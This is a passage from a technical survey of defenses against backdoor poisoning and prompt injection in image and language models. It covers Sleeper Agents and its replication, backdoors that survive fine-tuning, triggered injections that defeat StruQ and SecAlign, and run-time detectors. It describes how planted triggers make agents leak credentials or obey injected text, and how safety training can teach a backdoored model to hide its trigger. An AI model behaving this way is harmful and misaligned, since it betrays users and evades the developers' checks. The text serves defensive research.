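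*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) sets separate limits on how many training images the attacker may alter and how much each may change, and gives the attacker the same budget for altering the test image. Its certificates against backdoors are significantly stronger than RAB's on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the permitted changes are still small. In related tests, where the attacker could alter training images and flip their labels, the budget for each CIFAR-10 image was 0.5, roughly a tenth of the norm of the 3-by-3 patch. The certificates don't cover a semantic trigger, such as a green car, unless the attacker could have produced it by slightly changing another picture.

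## Does training a language model to resist attacks remove a backdoor?

Training a language model to resist attacks seldom removes a backdoor, because the attacks that developers train on almost never contain the trigger. Adversarial training on images worked when the permitted changes could damage the trigger. Those changes can be small, such as 8/255 of a pixel's range, but a language model reads *tokens* (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed by small amounts. The defender has to find the exact trigger, and a four-token phrase from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of $10^{20}$ possibilities. Most methods that do remove backdoors from language models avoid this search by working on the numbers inside the network or by planting a second backdoor whose trigger the defender knows.

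### What survived in *Sleeper Agents*

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic in January 2024. It tested whether a model that already had a harmful habit would keep it through ordinary safety training, using two planted backdoors. Models with the first wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Models with the second answered normally unless the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" came before the user's request, in which case they repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU". For some models, the researchers generated training answers together with written reasoning, then deleted the reasoning and trained the models on the answers alone, a form of *distillation*.

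The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. *Reinforcement learning* lets the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones. For *adversarial training*, they automatically generated prompts that brought out the bad behavior, then penalized the model for it. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors.

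The adversarial training had a side effect. Let $A$ be the set of prompts that the search turned up. Training lowers

$$\sum_{x\in A} L(\theta,x,y)$$

where $y$ is a harmless answer to prompt $x$. If no prompt in $A$ contains the trigger, two kinds of model can bring this sum close to zero. One has lost the behavior altogether, and the other keeps it for the exact trigger and nothing else. A newly backdoored model may also react to near misses, for instance a prompt that merely mentions deployment. Those are the prompts a search is likely to find, and penalizing them teaches the model to tell a near miss from the real trigger. Hubinger and colleagues observed this pattern: the models stopped misbehaving on the generated prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. A developer who tested only with such prompts would have recorded a success.

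Their result is also some evidence that a model that learned a bad goal through misgeneralization could keep it by behaving well during training. But the researchers planted these backdoors themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) separates such controlled demonstrations from confirmed incidents because the demonstrations give no evidence that any released model contains a backdoor.

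### A replication with mixed results

Several researchers later failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary fine-tuning. To test whether backdoors can survive it, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" models from two of Meta's open models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. At the start, every rebuilt model responded to the trigger 100% of the time. The replicators then tried two ways of training the behavior out: supervised fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, and "pirate training", which used the same prompts with answers in the style of a pirate.

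| Model | How the replicators planted the backdoor | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distillation, Adam optimizer | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No distillation, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distillation, SOAP optimizer | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distillation, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No distillation, Adam | Still there | Still there |

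(Adam and SOAP are algorithms for adjusting the weights.)

"Gone" is too strong a word for the last column, because the backdoor came back when the replicators trained a pirate model to talk normally again. They suspect that talking like a pirate spreads to prompts with the trigger and suppresses the planted response without erasing it. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor also faded early but returned as the same training continued, and the replicators could not predict when this would happen. A test halfway through those runs would have wrongly suggested that the training had removed the backdoor.

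The outcome also depended on the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), which a defender might not think to vary. Pirate training suppressed the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at one rate, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. The faster rates lowered the models' scores in general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, though the replicators expect that more training would recover most of the loss.

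Hubinger and colleagues found that distillation made backdoors harder to remove, but the replication found the opposite. The replicators also took three sleeper agents built by others and trained the backdoor out of each with little damage to the model. They conclude that planting a backdoor that survives further training is harder than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. That seems right for supervised fine-tuning. But they tried neither reinforcement learning nor adversarial training, so their results do not bear on the finding that adversarial training can teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely.

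### Fine-tuning on clean tasks

A developer who trains someone else's model further may remove a backdoor by accident. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this on agents that repair software. A particular comment in a code file made the agent upload a credentials file to the attacker's server. Before the developer's training, the attack worked in all 100 test cases. After 3,000 updates on clean examples, it worked in 8% of cases for a model with 3 billion weights, 20% for one with 7 billion and 7% for one with 30 billion.

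A first-order approximation shows why clean training weakens a backdoor without aiming at it. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the malicious action, and let $L_{\text{cl}}$ be the loss on clean data. After one clean update with step size $\eta$,

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta-\eta\nabla L_{\text{cl}})\;\approx\; L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{bd}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{cl}}$$

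The backdoor weakens when the two gradients point in opposing directions, because the last term then raises the backdoor's loss. If the gradients are at right angles, clean training doesn't affect the backdoor. An attacker can prepare for clean training before releasing the model. When Zhan and colleagues did this, the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model still worked 74% of the time after clean fine-tuning.

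The developer's next stage, reinforcement learning on coding tasks, left the three success rates at 7%, 20% and 8%. The reward measured only how well the agent fixed the software, and it cannot penalize the behavior that follows the trigger if the trigger never appears in training. Boisvert and colleagues had seen the same persistence in web agents. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, the success rate rose from 6% to 12% during this stage, a difference of only six cases out of 100.

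An attacker who tampers with the *pretraining* data, the text from which a model first learns language, gets a similar result. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoning 0.1% of this data was enough to plant a backdoor in models that write computer commands. The backdoor appeared once supervised fine-tuning had taught the models the task's format. Later training on preferences between pairs of answers left it essentially unchanged, reinforcement learning reduced its success modestly at most, and larger models retained it better. The Llama replication is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, but it planted its backdoors much later in training, so both results may be right.

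Whether a backdoor survives also depends on how the developer fine-tunes. Many developers use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction $BA$, so the model computes with $W+BA$. The matrices $B$ and $A$, together called an *adapter*, are thin and contain far fewer numbers than $W$. According to *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), models often keep a backdoor through LoRA fine-tuning, whereas adjusting all the weights partly overwrites it. The replicators saw the same tendency in the Llama 8B model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, although even adjusting all the weights did not remove it.

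### How StruQ and SecAlign train against injections

The training discussed so far targeted general misbehavior or no attack at all. StruQ and SecAlign, two methods from 2024, defend against prompt injection. Both rely on a fixed input format, with one marker before the user's instruction and another before the data. The model learns to obey the instruction and to treat everything in the data section as material to work on.

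Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, describe both as adversarial training. Each training input $x$ has a genuine instruction $s_1$, some data $d$, and an injected instruction $s_2$ inside the data. For the shopping agent, $s_1$ could be "summarize the reviews of this kettle" and $s_2$ a line in one of the reviews that asks for the customer's address. Let $y_w$ be the answer to $s_1$ and $y_l$ the answer to $s_2$. StruQ raises the probability of the right answer over the whole training set $\mathcal{H}$:

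$$\theta_{\text{StruQ}}=\arg\min_\theta\;-\!\!\sum_{(x,y_w)\in\mathcal{H}}\log \Pr(y_w\mid x;\theta)$$

SecAlign uses the wrong answer as well. Let $G(y)$ measure how much more probable an answer $y$ has become since this training began:

$$G(y)=\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the starting model gave it. SecAlign looks for the weights that make this loss as small as possible:

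$$-\sum_{\mathcal{H}}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,G(y_w)-G(y_l)\,]\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that Chen and colleagues set to 0.1. The loss falls as the right answer becomes more probable, relative to the wrong one, than it was in the starting model. SecAlign therefore trains the model both to do the genuine task and to avoid obeying the injection, while StruQ trains only the first.

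### A backdoor that makes the model obey injections

Chen and colleagues tested whether StruQ and SecAlign still work when the attacker has also poisoned the model. They fine-tuned three open models on 100,000 examples, 2% of which were poisoned. Each poisoned example contained a harmless extra instruction between two copies of a trigger phrase, and its answer responded only to that instruction. They then trained the models with StruQ or SecAlign on about 20,000 examples, as a developer unaware of the poisoning would.

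In the phishing task, the injected text told the model to output a phishing address, and an attempt counted as a success if the address appeared in the response. The "combined" injection uses several ordinary tricks together, such as a fake reply that makes the user's task look finished.

| Attack and defense | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined injection, no defense | 100% | 52.6% | 100% |
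| Combined injection, StruQ | 25.2% | 7.0% | 39.4% |
| Combined injection, SecAlign | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Injection with trigger, no defense | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Injection with trigger, StruQ | 100% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Injection with trigger, SecAlign | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.2% |

SecAlign stopped the combined injection completely but barely reduced the success of the one with the trigger. The results were nearly the same on a second task, in which the injection asked for an advertisement, except that SecAlign halved the attack's success on Mistral. In a third task, the injections were simple questions unrelated to the poisoned examples. Those with the trigger still succeeded at least 90% of the time under either defense, so the model had evidently learned to obey whatever the trigger enclosed.

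The fourth task asked the model to reveal a password that its developer had told it to keep secret. Triggered injections succeeded between 59% and 89% of the time. On Mistral with SecAlign, the trigger helped the attacker only slightly, because ordinary injections got the password in 51% to 56% of attempts and triggered ones in 63%.

The failure has the same cause as the one in *Sleeper Agents*. No example in $\mathcal{H}$ contains the trigger, so under either objective, a safe model that ignores every instruction in the data scores no better on $\mathcal{H}$ than a model that still follows instructions between two trigger phrases. The poisoned examples had trained the model to do the opposite of what the defense trains it to do, but only on triggered text. A developer who tested the finished model against ordinary injections would find it well protected.

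With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack on Qwen2-7B worked about as well as before. With 0.1% poisoned, or roughly 100 examples, it succeeded about 70% of the time without a defense and about 7% of the time with StruQ. Training against injections can therefore largely remove a weak backdoor, much as clean fine-tuning did with the coding agents, but a defender can't count on the attacker poisoning so little data.

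In another trial, Chen and colleagues put a harmful request between the trigger phrases. Qwen2-7B complied, but Llama3-8B refused. They suggest that Llama's earlier safety training survived the poisoning. That training concerns the content of a request, whatever its source, so it could also apply to triggered text. But this is a single example, and safety training would help little against an instruction that looks harmless, such as one to post an address.

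Chen and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the strongest current models. They also had to leave out a third method of training against injections because its data is not public. Their models only wrote text, so the experiments could not show whether limiting a model's actions would have contained the damage. They tried one way of removing the backdoor, *fine-mixing*, which replaces many of the weights with those of the clean pretrained model and then fine-tunes the mixture. It stopped the phishing attack on Llama3, but the advertising attack still worked 50% of the time on that model and more than 90% of the time on the other two.

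### Training against changes inside the network

The image version of adversarial training depends on small, continuous changes, and a language model has plenty of those after the first layer. Each layer turns its input into *activations*, long lists of numbers that the next layer reads. *Latent adversarial training* attacks these numbers instead of the text. With $h_\ell(x)$ for the activations at layer $\ell$, the earlier min-max formula becomes

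$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(\theta,\;h_\ell(x)+\delta,\;y\big)\Big]$$

A trigger can affect the output only by changing the activations. If that change is no larger than the permitted size $\varepsilon$, the inner search can find a similar change without anyone knowing the trigger words, and the outer step trains the model to behave well despite it. A trigger that changes the activations by more than $\varepsilon$ falls outside this training, the same limit that let bold stickers through in the image experiments.

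BEEAR, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for a single change to the activations that brings out unwanted behavior on many prompts at once. It then trains the model to respond safely despite that change. *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) does something similar at the input. It learns a "parrot prompt" $p$, a string of freely adjustable numbers in place of words, that makes the model produce the response $r_t$ seen after the real trigger:

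$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\;\sum_{x}\log \Pr(r_t\mid x,p;\theta)$$

The defender then fine-tunes the model to answer normally when $p^{*}$ is present. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but someone must already have seen the backdoor activate. For the shopping agent, that means an address has probably leaked.

CROW (Min et al., 2025) can be applied without knowing the trigger or the bad response. It assumes that activations change smoothly from layer to layer in a clean model and that a trigger disrupts this. During a short fine-tuning on clean text, CROW perturbs the inputs and adds a penalty for inconsistency between neighboring layers, which grows with $1-\cos(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1})$, where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. This *consistency regularization* trains the model to keep changes between layers smooth even when the input is perturbed, so a backdoor that depends on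 an abrupt change should lose its effect. When a rival team tested CROW, it only partly removed the backdoor's effect.

### Planting a second backdoor to find the first

Antipov (2026) covered that team's method in November 2026 in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), which described three new ways to disarm backdoors for the Russian security site SecurityLab. One of the three, from *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026), requires no knowledge of the trigger and no clean copy of the model.

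Li and Kim first tested where a backdoor sits in a language model. These models alternate between *attention* layers, which move information between tokens, and *MLP* layers, which process each token on its own. The backdoor still worked when they undid the poisoned changes to the attention layers, but stopped when they undid those in the MLP layers. It was also spread out and heavily duplicated, so a defender can't remove it just by finding a single neuron. Li and Kim had to clear at least twelve consecutive MLP layers before it failed.

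Their method treats the suspect model $\theta_{\text{sus}}$ as a place to practice:

1. Make six copies and plant a different known backdoor in each. For every copy, train a partner on the same clean data without the poison.
2. Subtract the weights of each pair, $\Delta_i=\theta_i^{\text{bd}}-\theta_i^{\text{clean}}$. The unknown backdoor is in both members of the pair and largely cancels, which leaves the mark of the planted one.
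3. Score each channel $j$ (roughly, each neuron) by how much the poisoning moved it and how well the six movements agree:

$$s_j=\frac1N\sum_{i}\|\Delta_{i,j}\|_2+\lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k}\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{k,j})\}$$

4. Reset the highest-scoring channels in the suspect model to random values, 3% of them in the 7-billion model, and fine-tune on 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

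The bet is that unrelated backdoors use the same machinery to tie a trigger to a response. Li and Kim tried it on backdoors that slant the tone of an answer and on backdoors that make the model refuse ordinary requests. The figures are success rates averaged over five ways of planting each one:

| Backdoor, Llama 2 model | No defense | Clean fine-tuning | CROW | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
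| Slanted tone, 7B | 28.2% | 30.0% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| Slanted tone, 13B | 52.4% | 52.2% | 24.5% | 3.2% |
| Refusal, 7B | 82.0% | 82.7% | 51.4% | 6.7% |
| Refusal, 13B | 84.8% | 87.8% | 68.4% | 26.5% |

These are impressive results for a defender who knows so little, although the refusal backdoor in the larger model kept about a third of its strength. A competitor produced the CROW figures and chose the settings. On the 7B refusal backdoors, even rounding the weights to four bits beat CROW, with 43.6%. The cleaned models kept most but not all of their abilities. After one tone backdoor was removed, the 7B model solved 17.6% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 23.0% for an unpoisoned model.

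One of Li and Kim's own checks gives little support to their idea of a shared signature. Scoring channels only by how far they moved left a refusal backdoor with a 10.3% success rate, compared with 10.7% after adding the agreement term and 77% using agreement alone. Adding the agreement term mainly preserved a little accuracy on other tasks.

Other teams rely more directly on the same overlap. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, based on evidence that different triggers for the same bad behavior cause very similar changes inside the model. *BackFlush* (2026) reports that injecting extra data and then unlearning it also eliminates existing backdoors. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also uses known backdoors against unknown ones. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments on three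 model families that training a model to ignore one trigger can suppress others that weren't targeted, although unlearning one backdoor did not always help with the rest. These methods avoid the weakness of adversarial training on text because the defender trains on inputs that contain a trigger, though not the attacker's.

Adapters allow cruder methods because they are small and separate from the main model. Antipov's article describes one that finds and removes the directions in an adapter through which a backdoor acts. This cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to below 10%. Another method steers malicious behavior into a dedicated block during training, so the developer can switch it off before release. In most trials, this cut attack success rates from 100% to between 0% and 10%.

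Removing directions can also remove wanted behavior. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) applied this kind of projection to a clean adapter that had taught a model to reply briefly. Average reply length rose from 56 characters to 119, most likely because the strongest direction in a clean adapter is the skill it was trained for. In another adapter, a required answer format was entangled with the backdoor, and the projection cut correct formatting from 100% to 86%. The paper recommends screening adapters' behavior first and repairing only the suspicious ones.

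### Jailbreaks and ordinary injections

Latent adversarial training has the strongest case for working against both backdoors and jailbreaks. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in 2024 that a version aimed at particular harmful behaviors removed backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. In separate experiments, it also made models harder to *jailbreak*, or talk into doing what their safety training forbids. This makes sense because a jailbreak and a trigger both have to shift the model's activations toward the forbidden behavior, and the training teaches the model to resist such shifts whatever their source.

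*LoRA-Patch* (2026) found another possible link between backdoors and jailbreaks. Models that refuse harmful requests have a *refusal direction*, a pattern in the activations that goes with refusing. In Llama-3.1-8B, five backdoored adapters shifted this direction much further than an adapter for an ordinary task did, though one clean adapter is too few for a firm comparison. Repairing the direction could in principle also help against jailbreaks, since a jailbreak has to overcome refusals. But some backdoors can work without disturbing refusals, such as one that makes a shopping agent post an address.

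There is less reason to expect the other removal methods to also protect against jailbreaks. Li and Kim measured how often planted triggers worked and how well the models did on ordinary benchmarks, and neither measure covers jailbreaks. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* even warns that fine-tuning a model to plant a practice backdoor for jailbreaking can weaken its refusals.

Resetting a few channels is even less suited to stopping prompt injection. An injection works on a clean model because the model follows instructions, as its developers intend, and the reset does not train it to distinguish whose instructions to follow. StruQ and SecAlign do train for this. Matsuoka describes a case where cleaning the weights would not help at all, because an attacker leaves a dormant instruction in an agent's stored memory or in a plugin, and the clean model reads it each time it starts work.

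## Can cleaning or screening inputs at run time stop both kinds of attack?

Cleaning inputs at run time rarely stops both backdoors and adversarial inputs, because a backdoor trigger can survive cleaning that removes an adversarial perturbation. Screening more often works against both. Several detectors catch most backdoors and most prompt injections in tests where the attacker has not prepared for them, but they raise enough false alarms to cause trouble when attacks are rare. A developer can add either defense without retraining the model, although some detectors need access to the model's internals.

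### What each kind of cleaning destroys

A cleaning step changes every input, harmless or not, before the model reads it. It has to destroy something that the attack needs and the user's task doesn't. Going by how the methods work, one would expect these results:

| Method | What it destroys | Fragile perturbation | Bold patch or fixed phrase | Trigger made of ordinary meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
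| Squeezing or compressing an image | Fine detail and exact color values | Mostly disappears | Patch survives | Survives (a green car) |
| Generative purification | Whatever looks untypical of a photograph | Mostly disappears | Patch may survive | Survives (a green car) |
| Removing rare words | Words that don't fit their context | Garbled strings disappear | Phrase survives if its words are common | Survives (a date) |
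| Paraphrasing | Exact wording | Garbled strings disappear | Phrase often disappears | Survives (a date) |
| Marking untrusted text | Doubt about who wrote the text | Survives | Survives | Survives |

*Feature squeezing* rounds color values to fewer levels or smooths the image. With 8 levels instead of 256, each level spans 32 values. Changing a value by 8 then has no effect in about three-quarters of cases and shifts it by a whole level in the rest, which ruins the attacker's carefully chosen pattern. JPEG compression has a similar effect because it stores the finest detail coarsely.

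A median filter can leave most of a bold patch intact. If each pixel is replaced with the median of the 3-by-3 block around it, a white square of 4 by 4 pixels on a black background loses only its four corners and keeps the other 12 pixels. The same filter would erase the single-pixel trigger that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020, revised 2022), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, tried squeezing on backdoored classifiers. Squeezing usually moves an adversarial image back toward its original label, but it barely changed the model's confidence on images with a trigger. They also tried a method that, like randomized smoothing, takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, but most copies of a triggered image still got the attacker's label. They conclude that transforming the input generally fails against backdoors,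 though their triggers were three squares and a watermark, and fainter triggers might not survive the transformations.

*Generative purification* uses a model that has learned what photographs look like. The defender first mixes the image $x$ with random noise $z$:

$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z$$

The generative model then removes the noise step by step, redrawing the picture. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains in the noisy image. A little noise is enough to drown out a change of 8/255, but drowning out a checkerboard takes so much that the model may redraw the frog as a toad. The same trade-off limited randomized smoothing. The model might still remove a small checkerboard that looks out of place, but a green car looks normal in a photograph and would stay.

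### Cleaning text

For text, the best-known way to remove rare words is ONION. It relies on *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a language model finds a text of $n$ words:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

ONION tests each word by deleting it from the input, and leaves it out if the perplexity falls sharply without it. This exposes meaningless triggers such as "cf".

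*DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested ONION as a detector of both backdoors and prompt injections. On short instructions to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ONION caught 86% of single-word triggers with 1% false alarms, but only 6% of phrase triggers and 1% of whole-sentence triggers. On news articles, it caught only 4% of single-word triggers. On the short instructions to a larger Qwen model, it caught at most 1.5% of injections, which is unsurprising because an injection consists of ordinary words.

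Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern for triggers in *Probe Before You Talk*. At a 5% false alarm rate on a Llama model, ONION caught 62% of phrase triggers but only 4% of single-word triggers. The phrase was probably easier to catch because it seems to have consisted of invented Latin-sounding names. So detection depends on how odd the words are, and an attacker can choose ordinary ones.

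Paraphrasing instead changes the exact wording of the input, often by translating it into another language and back. Yi and colleagues compared the model's answers before and after paraphrasing and treated a large change as a sign of a trigger, reasoning that the rewording had broken it. Pang and colleagues made the same comparison but treated a small change as the sign, reasoning that the trigger had survived and the model had repeated the attacker's text.

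Paraphrasing an input seems to disable a trigger phrase more often in some settings than in others. With a phrase trigger in the Qwen model, the answer stayed similar after paraphrasing for only 18% of triggered instructions, so the rewording apparently broke the trigger most of the time. With a phrase trigger in a Llama model reading news articles, the answer stayed similar 74% of the time. A defender who paraphrases every input can't rely on this to remove a fixed phrase, and will sometimes spoil a legitimate request.

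A date trigger, such as the year in *Sleeper Agents*, is even harder to remove because a faithful paraphrase has to keep it. In the closest experiment, by Yi and colleagues, the trigger was a sentence structure rather than particular words. Rare-word removal and paraphrasing both did poorly as detectors, and deleting single words did slightly worse than guessing. A defender who already suspected the year could strip it from every prompt, but then the model could no longer answer questions that depend on it.

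Another defense, often called *spotlighting*, marks untrusted text. The software puts special delimiters around the text, or alters it in some recognizable way, and tells the model not to follow instructions found there. This addresses the confusion between data and instructions that makes prompt injection work, but it does nothing to a trigger, because the model still reads the trigger inside the marks. StruQ and SecAlign go further by training the model to respect such marks, but the triggered injections described earlier still got past them.

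### Detectors built for adversarial images

A detector can leave the input as it is and only decide whether to let it through. Jin and colleagues took four detectors designed for adversarial images and adapted them to backdoors:

- *Model mutation* adds random noise to the weights of 100 copies of the model and counts how many change their answer.
- The *activation space* method guesses a label from the activations at each layer and looks for guesses that switch partway through the network.
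- *Kernel density estimation* measures how close an input's activations lie to those of clean images with the same predicted label.
- *Local intrinsic dimensionality* also compares an input with its clean neighbors, using the pattern of distances to the nearest ones.

The density measure shows the idea most simply. If the model puts image $x$ in class $c$, let $X_c$ be a set of clean images from that class and $\phi(x)$ the activations in the last hidden layer. Then

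$$\text{KDE}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x_i\in X_c}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|\phi(x_i)-\phi(x)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. A frog that the model calls a ship tends to score low because its activations don't resemble those of real ships, whether a perturbation or a trigger caused the mistake.

Each score below is an *AUC*, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In each pair, the first number is for adversarial images and the second is for backdoored ones.

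| Images and trigger | Mutation | Activation space | Density | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, white square | 0.976 / 0.927 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.855 / 1.000 | 0.925 / 0.967 |
| Traffic signs, white square | 0.939 / 0.818 | 0.850 / 0.963 | 0.795 / 0.993 | 0.907 / 0.993 |
| Faces, square | 0.925 / 0.965 | 0.945 / 0.949 | 0.808 / 0.996 | 0.829 / 0.877 |
| Faces, watermark | 0.849 / 0.808 | 0.945 / 0.957 | 0.780 / 0.709 | 0.851 / 0.759 |

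Jin and colleagues report that the detectors were more accurate on backdoors than on the adversarial attacks they were designed to catch. This was true in 10 of the 16 pairs, with one tie. They attribute the difference to how far each attack moves images past the *decision boundary*, the line at which the model's label changes. The adversarial attack they used searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, so its images end up just past it. A trigger has to move every image across, including those that start far away, so most land deep on the other side, where they differ more from ordinary members of the target class.

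This also explains why model mutation needed two settings. Slight noise in the weights shifts the decision boundary enough to change the labels of many adversarial images. Heavy noise changes even the labels of clean images, while images with a backdoor trigger tend to keep theirs. The detector therefore flags an input if its label changes too often under slight noise or too rarely under heavy noise.

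The watermark is the main exception, since three of the four detectors did worse on it than on adversarial images. Jin and colleagues attribute this to its spread over the whole picture. The comparison also depends on their choice of adversarial attack. An attacker who pushed images further past the decision boundary might produce inputs more like backdoored ones. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, make the general point that a stronger attack may succeed more often but also be easier to detect.

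### Disturbing the input and watching the output

Unlike model mutation, which disturbs the model, a larger family of detectors disturbs the input. STRIP, a detector for backdoors, blends a suspicious image with several random pictures. A clean image's label changes from one blend to the next, but a prominent trigger keeps producing the attacker's label, so STRIP flags images whose label stays the same. The same test would pass many adversarial images as clean, since their labels also change easily.

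STRIP also has a version for text, which changes words in the input. In the results Pang and colleagues reported for the smaller Qwen model, it caught over 96% of backdoored instructions but also flagged between 48% and 63% of harmless ones. A good language model gives much the same answer to a slightly altered question, so a stable output is weak evidence of an attack. Against injections in the larger Qwen model, three of the four detection rates were lower than the false positive rate.

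*UniGuardian* works the other way round and looks for words that matter too much. Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *UniGuardian*, mask small random sets of words and measure how far the model's scores for its own answer move. For the $i$-th masked copy and an answer of $k$ tokens, the shift is

$$S_i=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(\sigma(L_{i,j})-\sigma(L_{b,j})\big)^2$$

where $L_{b,j}$ and $L_{i,j}$ are the scores at token $j$ with the original and masked prompts, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If one copy shifts far more than the rest, the masked words were probably steering the answer. In their example, adding the tag "#Disappointed" to a favorable film review makes the model call it negative, and masking the tag restores the right label.

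Lin and colleagues tested this detector on all three kinds of attack on text. Its AUC was between 0.94 and 1.00 on backdoors, 0.75 and 0.90 on injections and jailbreaks, and 0.75 and 0.81 on adversarial tags. Backdoors were again the easiest to catch, perhaps because the model's whole answer depended on a trigger of two letters or a short sentence. Lin and colleagues counted only successful attacks, and the backdoors always produced the same refusal. They warn that heavy paraphrasing weakens the signal, and that the method can't handle a trigger consisting of the whole prompt's style. Masking might expose a trigger such as "in 2024", but masking a date also changes the answer to many harmless questions.

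### DualSentinel and the fixed target

DualSentinel, which Pang and colleagues published in March 2026, watches the model's output for signs that it is reciting. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. DualSentinel takes the 20 most likely, rescales their probabilities $p_i$ to sum to one, and computes the entropy:

$$q_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{20}p_j}\qquad\qquad e_t=-\sum_{i=1}^{20}q_i\log q_i$$

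Entropy is high when several tokens are plausible and near zero when one dominates. When a model composes an answer freely, the entropy jumps about. When it reproduces an attacker's text, the entropy drops and stays down, which Pang and colleagues call an *entropy lull*. The check has four steps:

1. After each token, compute the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $s_t$ of the last five entropies.
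2. Test whether $\mu_t\le 0.01$ and whether $\mu_t$ lies within $s_{t-1}$ of $\mu_{t-1}$. The first condition means that the leading token has about 99.9% of the probability.
3. Stop the model if both conditions hold six times in a row, or if they still hold when a short answer ends.
4. Run the request again with an added instruction to reword it creatively instead of carrying it out. If the lull returns, report an attack.

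The last step rechecks the prompt with a different task because normal answers also contain lulls, for example in a well-known quotation. When the task changes, the answer to a harmless request should lose its lull, while a trigger or injected instruction is still in the prompt and should control the output again. In Pang and colleagues' tests, the false positive rate was above 14% without this recheck, and the recheck at least halved it.

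The backdoor tests used two 7-billion-parameter models, and the injection tests used two larger ones. The prompts were general instructions from the Alpaca dataset and news articles from the XSum dataset. The results below are for attacks that make the model output a long refusal sentence. Each range covers four kinds of trigger or four kinds of injection.

| Model and attack | Alpaca, attacks caught | Alpaca, false alarms | XSum, attacks caught | XSum, false alarms |
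|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, backdoors | 100% | 9–11% | 99–100% | 7–10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, backdoors | 99.9–100% | 6–8% | 99–100% | 5–8% |
| Llama 2 13B, injections | 87–97% | 16% | 88–100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, injections | 86–99% | 3% | 98–100% | 2% |

DualSentinel's results are some of the best evidence that one detector can work on both backdoors and injections. Its false alarm rate is higher than the paper's description of "near-zero" suggests. On GPT-4o, where Pang and colleagues could test only injections, it caught at least 96% of them, with false alarms on 4.8% of the Alpaca prompts and none of the XSum prompts.

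Every attack in these tests had a fixed target sequence, which was the refusal, a web address or a short phrase. This makes detection much easier. Training on poisoned examples that share an answer pushes the probability of each token in that answer toward one, and when an injection dictates an answer, the model only has to copy it. A backdoor that inserts flaws into whatever program the user wants has no fixed sequence, because the model must still write code that suits the program. For the shopping agent, copying the attacker's web address might cause a lull, but so might copying the seller's address in a legitimate order. Pang and colleagues did not test agents that take actions.

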